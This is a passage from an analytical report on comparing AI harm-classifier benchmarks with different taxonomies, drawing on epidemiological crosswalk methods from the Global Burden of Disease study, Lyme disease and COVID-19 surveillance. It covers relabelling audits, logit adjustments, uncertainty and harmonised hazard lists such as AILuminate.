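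The three models probably share some mistakes, because they learned from much of the same public text and their developers have broadly similar policies on harm. They may also have seen the source datasets, with the old labels, during training. RabakBench found a shared mistake in other systems. Singlish speakers talk of jumping down the "MRT track" (the metro line) to express frustration, but most of the classifiers that Chua and colleagues tested flagged the phrase as serious self-harm. If all three models misread an idiom like this, they would agree on the wrong label, and a benchmark with that label would count the same misreading by a classifier as correct.

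Checking for mistakes that the models share would add little work to the 12,327 samples that people have already judged. If people labelled a random 500 of the accepted samples without seeing the models' answers and found 15 errors, the error rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. SalamahBench goes further by reviewing the combined set after a person has settled the disputes between its two AI judges. One reviewer checks for prompts that are not really harmful, and another checks the categories of those that remain.

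GuardZoo later provided evidence on the question Khurana and colleagues raised. Mo and colleagues trained guard models on seven of the nine datasets and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. The models did much worse on those two, even though all nine datasets had been relabelled under the same taxonomy, which should have kept differences in definition small.

| Guard model after training on GuardZoo | F1 for unsafe, familiar sources | F1 for unsafe, new sources | Category F1, familiar sources | Category F1, new sources |
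|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The F1 score for unsafe samples also falls when harm is rarer, which could explain some of the drop. The category scores use only unsafe samples, so the number of safe samples cannot explain the drop in those scores.

This agrees with the earlier study that a shared definition does not guarantee that a classifier will work on new material, but it does not show that definitions are unimportant. Llama Guard 3's F1 score on the familiar sources rose from 0.70 before this training to 0.90 after it. The training taught it both the new taxonomy and the style of the material, so the gain cannot be divided between them.

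### Labels that change under one policy

Relabelling can also measure how far existing benchmarks depart from a common policy. In *CourtGuard* (2026), Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues took 1,785 samples from eight benchmarks and judged them under a policy that combined rules from MLCommons and OpenAI. They examined samples on which their classifier disagreed with the benchmark's label, and changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the classifier.

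They report that 14.4% of the ToxicChat labels and 14.7% of the BeaverTails labels changed. The other counts in the table are estimated from how much the accuracy of one version of their classifier rose after the audit. The directions of the label changes are inferred from the accuracy of ShieldGemma versions that flagged very little in these tests. Such a classifier's accuracy rises when labels change to safe and falls when they change to unsafe.

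| Benchmark | Samples | Labels changed | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 270 | 39 | To safe |
| BeaverTails | 150 | 22 | To safe |
| HarmBench | 210 | about 15 | To unsafe |
| WildGuard's test data | 445 | about 13 | Unclear |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 180 | about 4 | Unclear |
| JailJudge | 300 | about 3 | Unclear |
| XSTest | 180 | No visible change | – |
| AdvBenchM | 50 | No visible change | – |

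In total, at least 96 labels changed, 39 to unsafe and 57 to safe. The number of unsafe samples fell only from 817 to 799, a comparability ratio of 0.98, because the changes in HarmBench partly cancelled those in ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Deaths similarly moved both ways between causes under ICD-10.

Suleymanov and colleagues attribute many of the changes to what each benchmark was designed to label. HarmBench tests whether an attack made a model produce a clear instance of a particular harmful behaviour. Under a safety policy, the test is whether the answer would help somebody do harm. An answer can do that without meeting HarmBench's test, which is consistent with the direction of the changes. WildGuard's data has separate labels for a harmful prompt, a harmful answer and a refusal. Reducing them to one verdict causes problems when an answer opens with a refusal and then gives the instructions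 anyway. JailJudge already follows a policy close to MLCommons', and few of its labels changed.

ToxicChat's labels cover attempts to jailbreak a chatbot, or get around its safety training, even when they fail. Under a policy based on the chatbot's answer, a failed attempt counts as harmless. This may explain why most of the dataset's changed labels became safe.

Other changes corrected mistakes. In HarmBench, for instance, automated judging had missed some harmful content in languages other than English. Suleymanov and colleagues sometimes call the old labels noisy, and elsewhere say that a changed label does not mean the benchmark was wrong. Both can be true of different items. To distinguish mistakes from differences in definition, the auditors would also have had to judge each disputed item under the benchmark's original definition. A label that was correct under that definition but changed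 under the common policy would reflect a difference in definition.

The audit also favours the classifier used to select the items. The auditors did not check items where that classifier agreed with a wrong label, and every label they changed turned one of its errors into a correct answer. One version of that classifier gained 96 correct verdicts from the new labels, while Llama Guard 4 gained 52. A fairer audit would sample items at random, or include items on which any of several classifiers disagreed with the label.

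### One classifier, two very different scores

In the comparison that Suleymanov and colleagues ran before the audit, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 0.93 on XSTest and 0.32 on ToxicChat. It used the same written policy, based on MLCommons' rules, for both datasets. The gap of 0.61 is not necessarily due to ToxicChat's definition of harm.

The audit gives a rough estimate of how much the labels contributed to the gap. With the new labels, the score on ToxicChat rose by 0.18 to 0.50 and the score on XSTest stayed at 0.93, which closed about 30% of the gap. The share due to definitions could be larger, because the auditors did not review every label, or smaller, because some of the changes corrected mistakes.

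Differences in the prevalence of harm do not explain the rest. The published scores imply that about a third of the ToxicChat sample was harmful before the audit, compared with about a sixth of the XSTest sample. The higher prevalence should have helped the classifier on ToxicChat.

The material is a more likely cause. XSTest contrasts harmful requests with innocent ones that contain alarming words, and current classifiers handle most of them well. ToxicChat comes from real conversations with chatbots, which are messier. None of the classifiers in the comparison scored above 0.58 on it with the original labels, though several scored above 0.90 on XSTest. Even with the new labels, gpt-oss-safeguard appears to have missed more than half of the harmful ToxicChat conversations. Some of these misses may be classifier errors, and others may be conversations whose labels the auditors would have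 changed if they had reviewed them.

### What a published crosswalk should record

Relabelling gives better answers than a table but costs more and introduces new errors, so a sensible project would use both. It could convert a category by table when all of its items clearly belong in one category of the new taxonomy, and relabel the items in categories that split. In either case, other researchers need enough detail to check the decisions:

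- **The full rules on both sides.** These include the version, the date and the instructions to annotators. RabakBench's treatment of slurs about sexuality appears in its labelling instructions, and a reader of the category table alone would not learn of it.
- **What the label describes.** It may apply to the prompt, the answer or the whole conversation.
- **The type of each match.** A category may have an exact counterpart, a wider or narrower one, several, or none. The record should cover both directions and explain how the scoring treats items with no counterpart.
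- **The rule for every split.** If the crosswalk uses shares, it should give the dataset they came from and the number of items that people read.
- **How several labels became one.** RTP-LX, one of SalamahBench's sources, scores each prompt on eight kinds of harm. Abdelnasser and colleagues removed the general toxicity score and kept the category with the highest remaining one, which discards any second harm.
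- **Who made the matches.** Two people should match the categories independently and publish their disagreements. A second person might well have questioned the row for ShieldGemma's Dangerous Content.
- **The history of each relabelled item.** This means the old label, each judge's verdict, the final label and the reason for any change, with differences in definition kept apart from corrected mistakes.
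- **A check on undisputed items.** People should label a random sample of the items on which the models agreed.
- **The original source of each text.** Onuoha and colleagues found the same text under new labels in datasets that appear to be separate. A pooled benchmark could count such a text twice, or test a classifier on a text from its training data.

A record of the labelling decisions for each item lets a researcher reverse any they reject and recalculate the scores. For example, someone who considers slurs about sexuality to be hate could move those texts out of RabakBench's insults category without relabelling the rest.

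## The Global Burden of Disease study: adjusting figures to a reference definition

A researcher who has only published totals cannot relabel individual items. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates how many people have each disease and how much health they lose to it, often has to work from such totals. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington leads the study. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) presents the 2023 edition's estimates for 204 countries and territories. Surveys in different countries often define the same disease differently.

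*Global, regional, and national burden of low back pain, 1990–2020* (Ferreira, de Luca and colleagues, 2023) defines low back pain as pain between the lowest ribs and the buttocks that lasts at least a day. Many of its sources used other definitions. Some surveys asked about pain over the past month or the past year, and others counted only pain that limited people's activities. US insurance claims cover only people who sought care. Discarding these sources would have left much less data, so the GBD analysts estimated the figure each would have produced under the reference definition. The resulting estimate of 619 million people with low back pain in 2020 depends partly on those adjustments.

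IHME's training material calls the reference the "gold standard" and describes other figures as biased. Those terms fit self-reported weight, which weighing someone can show to be wrong. They fit back pain less well, because a survey that asks about the past year uses a different definition rather than giving a wrong answer. *Global, regional, and national stillbirths at 20 weeks' gestation or longer* explains that the analysts converted their data to three thresholds, at 20, 22 and 28 weeks of pregnancy. A reference definition of harm would also be a choice, and an analyst could convert flag rates to more than one definition.

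### Matched pairs and logits

Before 2019, the GBD mostly used a single model to estimate both the level of disease and the effect of each definition. The model compared all the surveys at once, with one set of terms for differences between countries and another for differences in method. IHME's *GBD training, June 2021* presents a simple version of this approach under the heading "How not to do a crosswalk". If surveys with a wide definition come from places with more disease, estimates from such a model can easily mix the effect of the definition with the real difference between places.

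The current method compares figures only where two definitions cover the same or a very similar population. IHME's *GBD training, August 2023* sets out the steps for a proportion such as prevalence:

1. Find pairs of estimates under two definitions, normally from the same place and year and for the same sex and age group. Data on the same individuals under both definitions are better still.
2. Convert each estimate p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.
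3. Subtract the reference logit from the alternative logit.
4. Fit a model to the differences, giving more weight to the more precise pairs.
5. Subtract the average difference from the logit of any other figure that uses the alternative definition, and convert the result back to a percentage.

The model in the fourth step is

logit(alternative) − logit(reference) = β + u + ε,

where β is the average difference, u is the amount by which a particular study or group of pairs departs from the average, and ε is sampling error. The analyst can add a term for age, for example, if the difference between the definitions changes as people get older.

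In an invented example, matched data give 6% under the alternative definition and 4% under the reference. The logits are −2.75 and −3.18, which differ by 0.43. Subtracting 0.43 from a logit divides the odds by 1.53. The table compares this adjustment with a plain ratio, which multiplies every figure by 4/6, much as a comparability ratio would.

| Figure under the alternative definition | Logit adjustment | Plain ratio |
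|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 12% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 60.0% |

The choice between the logit and a plain ratio hardly matters when harm is rare, but in many test sets for harm classifiers, a third to two-thirds of the items are harmful. The logit keeps every result between 0% and 100%, whereas using a plain ratio to convert 80% in the other direction, from the reference definition to the alternative, would give 120%.

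The logit adjustment can give a result that is possible but wrong. If two-thirds of the items that meet the alternative definition also meet the reference, whatever the harmful share, the correct conversion of 50% is 33.3%. The logit adjustment assumes instead that the ratio of the odds stays the same. Only matched data from material with a high harmful share can show which assumption fits better.

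### Carrying the uncertainty forward

An adjusted figure is less certain than the original. IHME calculates its standard error on the logit scale as

√(σ² + s² + γ),

where σ is the standard error of the original figure, s is the standard error of the predicted adjustment, and γ is the variance of u, the variation between studies. Suppose the 12% comes from a random sample of 1,000 items, s is 0.10, and the difference between the definitions varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.20.

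| Uncertainty included | 95% interval for the adjusted 8.2% |
|---|---|
| Sampling of the 1,000 items only | 6.9% to 9.7% |
| Also the average difference | 6.3% to 10.5% |
| Also the variation between studies | 5.2% to 12.6% |

More matched pairs would reduce s but not γ. Even an analyst who knew the average difference exactly would not know how far the difference in the next study would be from that average.

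### Motor neuron disease

*Supplementary appendix* (Cieza, Causey and colleagues, 2020) gives the adjustments that the 2019 edition made for motor neuron disease, a group of disorders that destroy the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The reference definition covers the whole group, but some surveys needed adjusting because they counted only amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common of these disorders. US insurance claims from 2000 also needed adjusting because they covered only a small, commercially insured part of the population. The adjustments come from the logarithms of plain ratios, which give almost the same results as logits for a disease this rare.

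| Source | Difference on the log scale (95% interval) | Factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of ALS only | −0.13 (−0.23 to −0.029) | 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) |
| US claims from 2000 | −0.026 (−1.2 to 1.1) | 0.97 (0.31 to 3.1) |

A survey limited to ALS finds about 88% as many cases as a survey of the whole group. If it reports 4.4 cases per 100,000 people, the adjusted figure is 4.4 / 0.88, or 5.0. Uncertainty in the factor alone gives a range of 4.5 to 5.6. The appendix describes each factor as the one "by which the alternative case definition is adjusted", which could lead a reader to multiply. That would give 3.9 cases per 100,000 for the whole group, fewer than the 4.4 for ALS alone. Anyone who publishes an adjustment factor should state whether to multiply or divide by it.

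An adjustment factor close to 1 can still greatly reduce a figure's weight in a model if the factor is uncertain. Dividing the claims data by 0.97 barely changes a figure, but the factor's interval runs from a third to three. Suppose an ALS survey and a set of claims each start with a standard error of 0.10 on the log scale, or about 10%, and the published intervals include all the uncertainty that adjustment adds. After adjustment, the standard error is 0.11 for the survey and 0.60 for the claims. Since a model weights figures by the inverse of their variance, the survey keeps about 79% of its original weight and the claims keep 3%.

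The evidence for the ALS factor is also thin. It comes from two studies of ALS that closely matched three broader ones.

### Linking two definitions through a third

Often nobody has compared a definition directly with the reference. IHME's *Chapter 4 Crosswalk* describes how a network of comparisons can fill the gap. If some studies compare A with B and others compare B with C, then

difference(C, A) = difference(C, B) + difference(B, A).

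A network model fits all the comparisons between definitions together, so comparing definition B with C improves the estimates for both, even when A is the reference. Ferreira and colleagues used such a model for the various definitions of back pain.

An analyst can also constrain the model using facts that follow from the definitions. In a smoking example, IHME required the adjustment for daily cigarette smokers to be no higher than the one for all current cigarette smokers, because the first group is part of the second. The same constraint would suit two harm taxonomies if one contained every rule of the other and more.

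Some figures differ from the reference in two ways, such as a different diagnostic test and a sample drawn only from cities. IHME's guide adds the two adjustments, which assumes that living in a city changes the result by the same amount whichever test people take. Adjusting a classifier's flag rate in this way for a different taxonomy and threshold would require a similar assumption. That assumption could fail badly, since a lower threshold may add many flags in one category and few in another.

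### Classifiers that never met

Suppose classifiers A and C have never run on the same test set, but each has run alongside classifier B. The figures are invented.

| Classifier | Flag rate on test set 1 | Flag rate on test set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Not run |
| B | 15% | 20% |
| C | Not run | 12% |

When both are compared with B, C flags less than A, even though C's published rate is higher. On the logit scale, C is 0.61 below B and A is 0.46 below B, which puts C 0.14 below A. On test set 1, where A flags 10%, C should flag about 8.8%.

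Suppose the difference between C and B has a sampling error of 0.10 and varies between test sets with a standard deviation of 0.30. The calculation has to allow for that variation twice, once for the test set used to measure the difference and once for the test set it is applied to. The 95% interval for C on test set 1 is then about 4% to 18%, which is too wide to tell whether A or C flags more. In practice, the analyst would have to take the 0.30 from other comparisons, because a single test set cannot show how much a difference varies between sets.

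RAG-Safety-Bench, in which three guard models scored the same answers, provides data for checking this adjustment. An analyst can treat its results for fraud, cyberattacks, chemical weapons, suicide and hate speech as five test sets, with WildGuard as classifier B. For each of the other two guards, the analyst can take its difference from WildGuard on one subject, use it to predict that guard's flag rate on another subject, and compare the prediction with the published rate. Five subjects give 20 such predictions per guard.

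| Guard | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.5 points | 11 points |
| ShieldGemma | 18 points | 33 points |

ShieldGemma's largest error comes from applying its difference on chemical weapons to cyberattacks, which predicts 37.5% when the model actually flagged 4.2%. This is a severe check, because whole test sets usually differ less than these subjects do. Still, errors of four or five points are large when the actual rates are mostly between 10% and 25%. Llama Guard agreed with WildGuard on individual answers more often than ShieldGemma did, which probably helps explain its smaller errors. When two classifiers flag mostly the same items, they have fewer disagreements that can change with the material.

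The method also cannot adjust a rate of exactly zero, because zero has no logit, and ShieldGemma's rate on fraud is close to that, at 0.2%. IHME advises analysts to leave a zero unchanged and widen its uncertainty. If the rate is zero because the classifier's taxonomy omits the harm, no adjustment can recover a rate from it.

### When the difference does not carry over

Every adjustment of this kind assumes that the difference between two definitions in the matched data also holds for the new material. This assumption can fail for a test set with many borderline prompts. Suppose both definitions count clearly harmful prompts, but only the alternative counts borderline ones. The original matched data had 40 clearly harmful prompts and 20 borderline ones in every 1,000, so the alternative definition gives 6% and the reference definition gives 4%, as in the earlier example.

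| Test set of 1,000 prompts | Clearly harmful | Borderline | Alternative | Reference | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched data | 40 | 20 | 6% | 4% | 4.0% |
| Rich in borderline prompts | 40 | 200 | 24% | 4% | 17.1% |
| No borderline prompts | 240 | 0 | 24% | 24% | 17.1% |

The last two test sets both have a rate of 24% under the alternative definition, so any formula that uses only that rate would give them the same estimate. The formula's estimate is about four times too high for one and seven percentage points too low for the other.

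The analyst could add a term for the share of borderline items, as the GBD does for age. To do that, the analyst would need matched data from test sets with different shares and a count of the borderline items in the new set. Running a small bridging study on the new items would often be simpler.

The same problem arose in the GBD with near vision loss, the difficulty in reading that comes with age. Two groups of surveys had asked people about their sight and also tested it. Self-reports showed more vision loss than the tests did in the US surveys, but less in WHO's surveys on ageing. Cieza and colleagues report that the analysts could find no plausible adjustment, so for 2019 they dropped the self-reported data and used only measured vision. An average of the two differences might have been close to zero, wrongly suggesting that neither group's self-reports needed adjusting.

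For schizophrenia, the analysts tested several adjustments, including one between cases over 12 months and cases at a single point in time. They applied none because none was statistically significant. This is a weaker reason than the one for vision loss, because a real difference can easily fail to reach significance when there are few matched pairs, and leaving out the adjustment also leaves out its uncertainty. The analysts did adjust the claims data for motor neuron disease, although the adjustment's interval was wide and included the possibility of no difference. Keeping an uncertain adjustment, with its full standard error, is more cautious.

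### Criticism of the adjustments

GBD researchers have published some of the criticism themselves. In *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, the report on the 2015 edition, they warned that adjustments based on sparse data can change substantially when new studies appear. They also called for more research on standard methods and on carrying the uncertainty into the final results. A country's estimate could therefore change between editions even without new data from that country.

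The move to matched pairs partly answers this. According to *Global burden of 369 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories*, the researchers made the change to increase transparency and standardise the method. A reader can now inspect a separate factor for each definition, as with motor neuron disease. But matching adds no data, and stricter matching leaves fewer pairs. The pairs also include validation studies whose participants were not always a random sample of the general population, so a difference measured accurately in those participants may not hold for other people. Adjustments estimated from a benchmark of difficult prompts may likewise be wrong for ordinary conversations.

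Another criticism concerns MR-BRT (meta-regression: Bayesian, regularised, trimmed), the software the GBD uses to fit its adjustments. "Trimmed" means that the model ignores a set share of the data, namely the points that fit it worst. *Challenges for Estimating the Global Prevalence of Micronutrient Deficiencies*, a review of the study's methods for vitamin and mineral deficiencies, points out that the analyst chooses this share, sometimes on qualitative grounds such as whether the average looks stable. In defence of trimming, Zheng, Barber and colleagues (2019) report in *Trimmed Constrained Mixed Effects Models* that their software recovers results more accurately than other available packages when the data contain outliers.

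Both points can be true, because an outlier can be a bad measurement or a good measurement from an unusual population. Suppose nine matched pairs show a difference of 0.4 and a tenth shows −0.6. Trimming the tenth raises the average from 0.3 to 0.4 and removes all the apparent variation between studies. This improves the result if the tenth pair contains a typing error. But if that pair comes from the only test set of real conversations, trimming it discards the only evidence that the adjustment does not carry over to them. An analyst who trims should publish the results with and without the trimmed pairs and explain what is unusual about those pairs.

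Analysts can also remove figures after adjusting them. Ferreira and colleagues excluded adjusted estimates of back pain that were far above the average for the same sex and location, which they considered implausibly high. An adjusted figure can be too high because the survey was poor, or because the average adjustment did not suit that survey. A rule that removes only high figures tends to lower the final estimate.

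### Totals without items

Like a comparability ratio, the logit adjustment converts only totals. Converting 12% to 8.2% lowers the number of harmful prompts in a sample of 1,000 from 120 to 82. All 82 could be among the original 120, or only 60 could be, with the other 22 being prompts that the alternative definition permits. An operator who dropped the 38 flagged prompts with the lowest scores would match the adjusted total but might remove the wrong prompts.

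For the same reason, nobody can calculate precision, recall or F1 from an adjusted total. Governments use GBD figures to set priorities, and they can do that without knowing which people have back pain. A company can likewise use an adjusted figure when it publishes a yearly harm rate. But to block messages or train a new classifier under the reference definition, it would have to judge individual messages.

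## Agreeing on one definition: Lyme disease, COVID-19 and AI hazard lists

Bridging studies, crosswalks and statistical adjustments correct figures already produced under different definitions. Harmonised reporting is meant to make such corrections unnecessary by having several bodies use the same definitions and the same form. The United States tightened its common rules for Lyme disease in 2022, and the number of reported cases rose by more than two-thirds.

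### Lyme disease without the symptoms

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks. It usually begins with an expanding red rash and can later affect the heart, joints and nerves. Laboratories test for it by looking for antibodies in the blood. Before 2022, a positive test was generally not enough for an illness to count as a case. Health department staff also had to get details of the illness from the patient's doctor. In the worst-affected states this meant thousands of enquiries a year, although a new case there rarely led to any action. Several states cut back on the work, each in its own way, and many of their positive tests never entered the national count.

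Under the 2022 definition, laboratory evidence alone is enough to count a case where Lyme disease is common. Elsewhere, staff must still establish that the patient had a matching illness. CDC sets the dividing line at an average of 10 confirmed cases per 100,000 people over three consecutive years, which put 15 states and Washington, DC, in the high-incidence group.

The United States reported 62,551 Lyme disease cases in 2022, compared with an average of 37,118 a year from 2017 to 2019, according to *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* by Kugeler, Earley and colleagues. They left out 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic had disrupted reporting.

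| | Cases a year, 2017–2019 | Cases, 2022 | Per 100,000, 2017–2019 | Per 100,000, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 | 2.1 | 71.9 |
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 | 21.5 | 83.2 |
| Pennsylvania | 10,369 | 8,413 | 79.7 | 64.7 |
| New Hampshire | 1,506 | 1,085 | 109.4 | 78.8 |
| United States | 37,118 | 62,551 | 11.2 | 18.9 |

Under the old system, New Hampshire appeared to have about 50 times as much Lyme disease per person as neighboring Massachusetts, but their rates are similar under the new one. Massachusetts and New York, which had both changed their procedures before 2022, account for about two-thirds of the national increase. Rates elsewhere still range from 11 cases per 100,000 in Washington, DC, to 212 in Rhode Island, but uneven follow-up by health departments can no longer explain the differences.

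Kugeler and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the new way of counting, which they say rules out detailed comparison with older data. Health departments also knew when the illness began for only 5% of cases in 2022, down from 68% in 2017–2019. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses Lyme disease as an environmental indicator and had to revise every figure in it, according to the agency's *Technical Documentation* (2024). By September 2026, CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data* put the annual count above 80,000 and warned readers to consider five changes of definition since 1991 when looking at trends.

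The new rule also changes who is counted. Reported incidence roughly doubled among people aged 65 and over but rose by only 11.5% among children aged five to nine. Antibodies can last for years, so a positive test may reflect an old infection. *Lyme Disease Testing Practices, Wisconsin, USA, 2016–2019* (Kugeler, Scotty and colleagues, 2025) found that 6% to 15% of the people who tested positive each year in a Wisconsin health system had also tested positive in an earlier year. About three-quarters of them were 45 or older. The rule also misses patients whose doctor recognises the early rash, because antibodies have often not yet formed at that stage, which makes a test unreliable.

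### The forecast from old laboratory records

CDC had tried to predict the effect of the change in advance. For *Potential quantitative effect of a laboratory-based approach to Lyme disease surveillance*, Kugeler, Cervantes and colleagues asked the 15 high-incidence states for their records from 2012 to 2018, and ten supplied data. They calculated a comparability ratio for each state and year by dividing the number of people with qualifying laboratory evidence by the number of cases the state had reported.

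On average, 55% of the people with positive tests became reported cases. Another 23% remained "suspect" because nobody obtained the clinical details, and investigators ruled out 18%. (The averages do not add up to 100% because some states supplied only part of the data.) A laboratory rule would also count the last two groups as cases. It would exclude cases that doctors reported from the rash alone, which made up 18% of confirmed cases in the five states that could check.

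The forecast depended on which tests counted. Earlier definitions accepted a single antibody blot without the recommended screening test first. Keeping that rule would have produced 1.7 times as many cases as before. The 2022 definition dropped the rule, which lowered the forecast to 1.2 times as many, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 across states and years.

Cases in the high-incidence group rose by 73%, and six of its 16 members fell outside the forecast range. Some states had stayed out of the study because their procedures differed too much from other states', and Kugeler and colleagues warned that the effect in those states was unknown. Without Massachusetts and New York, the group's total rose by 26%, much closer to the forecast. Real changes in the disease and more sensitive tests may also have contributed. A bridging study for a shared harm taxonomy could go wrong in the same way if it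 recruited only operators whose practice was already close to the standard.

Counting positive tests without follow-up is much like counting a classifier's flags without human review. Where health departments obtained clinical details, 26% of the people with positive tests did not meet the old case definition. If everyone agreed to count every flag from one classifier, the counts would be uniform and take little work to produce, but they would include that classifier's false alarms.

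### Rebuilding the past in Nova Scotia

The Canadian province of Nova Scotia adopted a similar laboratory rule in 2023. Nsitem, Cram and colleagues (2026), in *Changing case definition*, applied the new definition to stored laboratory results from earlier years. It gave 4,238 confirmed cases from 2018 to 2022, compared with 1,745 under the old definition. Cases rose steadily over those years under the new definition but showed no clear trend under the old one.

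The ratio was 2.4 overall but rose sharply between 2019 and 2022. The published yearly differences match these totals only if they are percentages of the average of the two counts. On that reading, the new definition gave about 1.2 times as many cases as the old one in 2019 and about 4.6 times as many in 2022. Nsitem and colleagues report that follow-up of positive tests never fully recovered after the pandemic. The regional pattern also depended on the definition. The province's Western Zone, where infected ticks first became established, had most of the cases in every year under the new definition, but 15% or less in 2021 and 2022 under the old one. The old counts alone would have wrongly suggested that the disease was retreating from its main area.

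A more sensitive test introduced in April 2021 explains only part of the rise, since the upward trend remained after Nsitem and colleagues accounted for the test. They think doctors had under-reported symptoms, but accept that some of the additional people may never have had symptoms that met the old definition. Researchers cannot tell from laboratory results alone how many people belong to each group.

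Nova Scotia has a continuous series under its new definition because it kept the test results. It could not have continued the series under the old definition, because nobody now collects the clinical details that definition requires.

### Many national versions of WHO's definitions

WHO published common COVID-19 case definitions in January 2020 and revised them as knowledge grew. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* (Suthar, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) compared WHO's definitions with those in force on 1 January 2021 in the 25 countries with the most reported cases. In 23 of these countries (92%), the definitions differed from WHO's in some way.

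- **Suspected cases:** WHO combined symptoms with exposure, such as contact with a case. Fourteen countries broadly did the same, and ten required only symptoms. The United States instead relied on laboratory evidence such as an antibody test.
- **Probable cases:** Nine countries had no such grade. Of the 16 that did, 12 used the same three kinds of evidence as WHO.
- **Confirmed cases:** All 25 required a test, and 18 named the PCR test that WHO recommended. Ten also accepted antigen or antibody tests. Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Turkey required the patient to meet the suspected definition as well, so a positive test was not enough.

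Countries also differed in who could get tested. Nine tested only people with symptoms, which would lower their confirmed counts even if every country used the same definition.

The 92% figure exaggerates the inconsistency because it treats a missing symptom and a different laboratory test as equal departures. Every version of WHO's guidance said that countries might need to adapt the definitions, and a country short of PCR tests had good reason to accept other evidence, so the figure does not measure disobedience either. The study does not estimate how much the departures changed the counts, but Suthar and colleagues cite a very small Dutch reassessment that did so for SARS in 2002–2003. It found 21 suspected and two probable cases under WHO's latest definition, but nine suspected and no probable cases among the same patients under the Dutch definitions. Within China, changes of definition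 had already made COVID-19 counts hard to compare.

### Misreading a rule and reading a vague one

People can apply the same definition differently. In the German test described at the start, health departments chose the expected category for barely half of the written case examples, although they all used the same national definitions. This kind of test is called a round-robin test, after the practice of sending identical samples to several laboratories to see whether their results match. Each local department received 16 or 20 examples, consisting of copies of laboratory forms, doctors' forms and interview notes. The organisers randomly distributed different sets within each state, but included the same four salmonella examples in every set so that they could compare all the departments.

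Krause and colleagues then looked for patterns in the wrong answers. Some participants misread a clear rule, counting one high antibody reading as proof of infection when the definition required a rise between two readings. Other mistakes happened because the definitions were unclear. Some participants treated travel to a country where a disease is common as an "epidemiological confirmation", a term the definitions left vague. Participants also could not tell whether the symptoms in a list were requirements or examples.

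In a survey at the same time, 95% of local departments called the definitions useful, but only 18% found the clinical section unambiguous for every disease. The error rate in the test was higher than the everyday rate because the organisers chose borderline examples and rare diseases such as polio.

Krause and colleagues rewrote the definitions as checklists that state how many symptoms a case needs, moved background information to a separate section and added a glossary. They also sent every participant a book of the 68 examples with the correct answers and the reasons for them. The threefold difference in odds makes the evidence for checklists look stronger than it is, because each disease had only one format and the advantage disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between diseases. The diseases with checklists may have been easier to classify.

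People who label AI conversations have similar difficulties. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement: annotators may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or annotators may hold different values. A majority vote doesn't distinguish between these causes, although each has a different remedy: better training for misunderstandings, clearer wording for ambiguity, and a decision about whose view should count when values differ.

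Their method infers each annotator's working rules from the labels:

1. A language model notes which features are present in each conversation, such as "user asks for advice" or "model asks a follow-up question".
2. Software finds a short set of rules, built from these features, that predicts when a given annotator will answer "unsafe".
3. The researchers compare these rules with rules derived in the same way from experts' labels. Any additional rule suggests where the annotator departs from the experts.

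Oesterling and colleagues applied it to DICES, a dataset in which 123 annotators each rated the same 350 conversations, with instructions to judge only the chatbot's reply. Some annotators still called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had answered safely. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as misreading the task. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

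In tests on language models acting as annotators, the inferred rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels in one dataset and left the rest unexplained. The rules also do not show why an annotator follows them. An annotator who marks the whole conversation as unsafe may have misread the instruction, or may have understood it and disagreed. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. One check would be to explain the rule and have the annotator label the items again, which should remove most misreadings but leave disagreements over values.

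### AILuminate and its adopters

For AI harms, the closest thing to a common text is the hazard list of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. Version 1.0 has 12 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm and sexual content. The benchmark also uses its own group of classifiers to score answers and turns the results into letter grades, so developers who borrow only the list do not get that common scoring.

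Meta, a Brazilian team and the team behind the Arabic benchmark SalamahBench have each adapted the list. The Brazilian team wanted a classifier small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Their paper, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), explains that they chose a public standard because verdicts under a private taxonomy are not comparable between systems.

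| Adopter | Categories | Changes to the 12 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Adds elections and abuse of code-running tools |
| SalamahBench | 11, plus "Others" | Leaves out specialised advice |
| da Cruz Filho and colleagues | 7 | Merges most hazards, widens specialised advice and adds leaks of company secrets |

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues put weapons with violence, and defamation with hate, because some hazards had too few public examples to train a separate category. They left out abuse of code-running tools because their system cannot run code, and they left out elections because they considered that part of the standard unstable.

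Together, however, the changes reduce what an analyst can compare. The analyst cannot separate merged categories without reading the items, so a comparison of all three has to use the broadest grouping. That leaves five groups: violence and weapons, hate and defamation, sexual content and crimes, self-harm, and non-violent crime. The comparison excludes advice because one adopter omits it and another widens it. It also excludes privacy and intellectual property because the Brazilian category includes company secrets as well.

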